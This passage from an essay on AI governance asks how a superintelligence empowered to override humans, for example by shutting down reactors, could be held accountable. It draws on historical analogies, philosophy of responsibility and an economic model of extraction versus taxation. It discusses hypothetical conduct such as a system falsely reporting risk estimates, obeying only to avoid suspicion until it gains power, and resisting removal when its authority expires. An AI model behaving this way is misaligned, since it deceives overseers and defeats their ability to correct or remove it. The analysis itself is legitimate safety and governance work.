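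Judges also depend on other people to carry out their decisions, because they have no army and no control over public money. A charter could copy this arrangement by letting the system order a shutdown but leaving people to operate the switches. Those people could refuse an order they thought was wrong, though they would sometimes refuse a correct one.

Ancient Athens examined its officials' conduct closely, but, as *Dangerous Counsel* describes, citizens who voted in the assembly or sat on juries did not have to explain their votes, and nobody could punish them for how they voted. *As If They Could Be Brought to Account* argues that Athenian practices still encouraged these citizens to justify their decisions to an imagined authority. In one trial, the prosecutor Apollodorus asked jurors what they would tell their wives and daughters if they acquitted Neaera, a foreigner accused of living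 as an Athenian's wife. Voters today are similarly free from formal accountability, and *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026) treats that freedom as part of what makes a democracy.

Developers might train a system to ask itself how it would justify a shutdown to the families of people who died in the outages. That could improve its decisions, but it would not make the system comparable to an Athenian juror. According to *The Idiōtēs and the Tyrant* (2014), one justification for excusing jurors from accountability was that ordinary citizens were comparatively weak and powerless. That would not excuse a superintelligence, which might decide alone rather than cast one vote among hundreds. Jurors also lived among people whose opinions mattered to them.

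The Roman dictator is a closer analogy to a superintelligence that overrides humans. In an emergency, the Senate could give one man full authority for up to six months, to protect the existing order but not to change it. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost attributes the arrangement's success to three conditions: a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, he belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and he faced consequences if he refused. None of these would reliably hold for a superintelligence.

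### Whether an AI can be morally answerable

An apology from the system would mean little to the bereaved families if the system could not be sorry. Philosophers of responsibility disagree about what an agent needs before others can properly demand an answer from it or blame it.

David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, separates answerability from accountability. In his account, someone is answerable for an act that reflects their judgement about reasons, so that it makes sense to ask why they did one thing and not another. Accountability, which he connects with blame, also depends on people's relationships and what they can demand of each other. In later work, he ties accountability to the ability to take other people's interests and feelings seriously.

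A superintelligence could probably be answerable in this sense. Tests on a frozen copy might show whether the steel scans were among its reasons. It is much less clear whether it could take anyone's grief seriously rather than just predict what a grieving person would like to hear.

*Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) argues that the usual worries about AI and responsibility miss the main problem, which is that AI systems are not vulnerable to people in the way people are to one another. Even people often don't know why they act or fully control what they do, yet others hold them responsible, partly because praise and blame teach them to act better. This depends on people being vulnerable to one another. An engineer whose mistake killed 300 people might be unable to sleep and might lose her friends. If a superintelligence had no comparable stake in what people thought of it, their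 anger could not teach it anything.

Developers could try to build a system that did care about being punished. But if they trained it to express remorse, the forum would find it hard to tell whether the remorse was real. Building a system that can suffer so that people can punish it might also be cruel.

The families might want to see someone punished anyway. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that when robots cause harm, people may look for a culprit and find nobody who deserves retribution. After a mistaken shutdown, they might make a scapegoat of the engineer who last updated the system. Danaher also considers that such cases might persuade people to rely less on retribution. The forum should punish developers and officials only for their own conduct, such as hiding a test in which the system had exaggerated a danger.

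### Consequences that people can impose alone

Without punishment, people could still respond to a bad override in several ways, some of which need the system's cooperation more than others:

| Consequence | What people can do alone | What they need from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Pay the families from escrow | It must leave the money alone |
| Public censure | Publish the forum's verdict | It must care about the verdict, if censure is to change its conduct |
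| Reversal | Restart the reactors | It must not close them again |
| Lapse of authority | Let its permission expire | It must stop overriding people |
| Narrower trigger | Raise the trigger from 5% to 20% | It must obey the new limit and report its estimates honestly |

Compensation is the most secure of these measures. Censure can be useful even when the system ignores it, because it may inform other countries deciding whether to adopt a similar charter and hospitals deciding whether to buy from the same developer.

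Ending the system's authority is more effective if the system relies on human help. Once its permission expires, control-room staff have no duty to carry out its orders, and police can stop anyone who does. If a shutdown needs 200 people to cooperate, the loss of authority may be enough to prevent it. If the system operates the reactors directly, the next shutdown would be illegal, but the system could still carry it out.

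Raising the risk threshold for an override is the least reliable option, because a dishonest system can claim a 20% risk as easily as a 5% one. Limiting what the system may do would be better, for instance by forbidding it to close more than 10 reactors at a time. Anyone can count closed reactors, so people would at least know when it broke the rule.

### Bargaining with a system that nobody can punish

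People might also have economic leverage. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models a system that doesn't care about human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson starts with a case in which people can punish theft, then removes their advantages one at a time.

Even when people can punish a theft, they will do so only if the punishment harms them less than the theft does. The same could be true of overrides. If hospitals and the power grid depended on the superintelligence, and switching it off would kill 5,000 people, a threat to switch it off over an override that killed 300 would not be believable. People therefore need to maintain backup ways to run essential services in advance.

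If people can't punish the system but can flee to a rival one, it has a reason to take less, because its future supply would leave with them. If they can't flee either, the system still has what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest" in their output. People who lose everything produce less the following year. Thompson compares stealing everything with taking a regular share, which he calls taxation. The system prefers taxation if:

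δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the system gets by stealing everything in the first year, s is what it can steal in each later year, and T is its yearly income from taxation. The discount factor, δ, is how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the system prefers taxation when δ is at least two-thirds.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the system deals with people only once and has no interest in their future. People produce only enough to live on unless the system pays them in advance, so it can't get the extra zinc by stealing it. Suppose trading with people is worth 10 to the system and ignoring them is worth 6. It pays in advance if it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is too impatient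 to wait for delivery.

These results depend heavily on the system wanting what people make. Thompson argues that even a system better than people at everything would leave some work to them, because its time would be worth more elsewhere. That would give people something to sell, but the price might not cover their food or the land they live on. If the system would gain more from covering farmland with solar panels than from trading with the farmers, being able to trade would not protect them.

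The advance-payment case also assumes that the system can steal goods but cannot force people to produce them. Thompson considers slavery elsewhere and argues that a patient owner would keep its slaves healthy and productive, but that is not reassurance about accountability. All of these cases also require people to act together, because a threat to stop producing would fail if enough of them secretly made their own deals.

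Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could live indefinitely. But it might expect to lose its position, which would make it less patient. If it has a 50% chance each year of losing everything to a rival, it should value next year's zinc at no more than half of this year's. In the example above, it would then steal everything at once. Thompson warns that building AI systems to care only about the short term could have the same effect.

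The charter's expiry dates create a similar danger. They limit a system that people can remove, but a system that could resist removal for a few months might use that time to take what it wanted.

It is also unclear what leverage people would have over a system that needed nothing from them. Thompson suggests that they could pay it to reduce the harm it causes, but does not explain what payment it would want. A superintelligence with the power to override people might be such a system, since it would aim to prevent catastrophes rather than acquire resources.

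Even if the leverage worked, it would protect people only to the extent that they were useful to the system. A system that wanted human output would avoid needless power cuts because they would stop factories. It would have no such reason to avoid killing hospital patients who produced nothing it wanted, and those patients might make up many of the 300 deaths.

Thompson describes one possible step towards accountability. The system might promise to follow due process before taking anything from people, because they produce more when they feel secure. But it would keep that promise only while doing so benefited it, and it would have no reason to admit a mistake that people had not noticed.

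### Accountability or informed trust

One test of whether the system is accountable is what would happen if it refused to open its record. If the operators could respond by restarting the reactors and keeping them running, the system would face a consequence it could not avoid. That limited form of accountability would satisfy Lindberg's definition. If refusing had no consequence, any explanation the system gave would be voluntary.

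Such a system might still answer every question for decades. Rost describes several reasons a superintelligence might accept limits it could overcome. It might genuinely value them, or conclude that keeping people's trust helped it govern well. The forum could not easily tell whether the system had one of these motives or cooperated because it had not yet had to give anything up.

Better evidence would come from cases where the system obeys an order it thinks is dangerous. Suppose the legislature orders the reactors to restart while the system still believes the risk is 12%. Suppose also that a system that sincerely accepts human control would obey 95% of the time, while one that is only waiting for more power would obey 60% of the time, to avoid suspicion. A judge who initially considered the two equally likely should be about 61% confident that the system is sincere after it obeys. Several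 such cases would raise that confidence further, but a patient system could obey every time until it had enough power to refuse.

If compliance depends entirely on the system's own values, people should call the arrangement trust, even if it is called accountability in the charter. Records, tested forecasts and published reasons would make that trust better informed. People could use them to discover that their trust was misplaced while there was still time to act, and to choose which powers to keep. But people who mistook informed trust for accountability might give up those powers too easily.

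The people who build the system or give it power could still be held fully accountable. A court can fine a developer that hid bad test results, and voters can remove legislators who let the system control the reactors directly. If humans cannot later take back that control, the decision to grant it may be the last one for which anyone can be held accountable.
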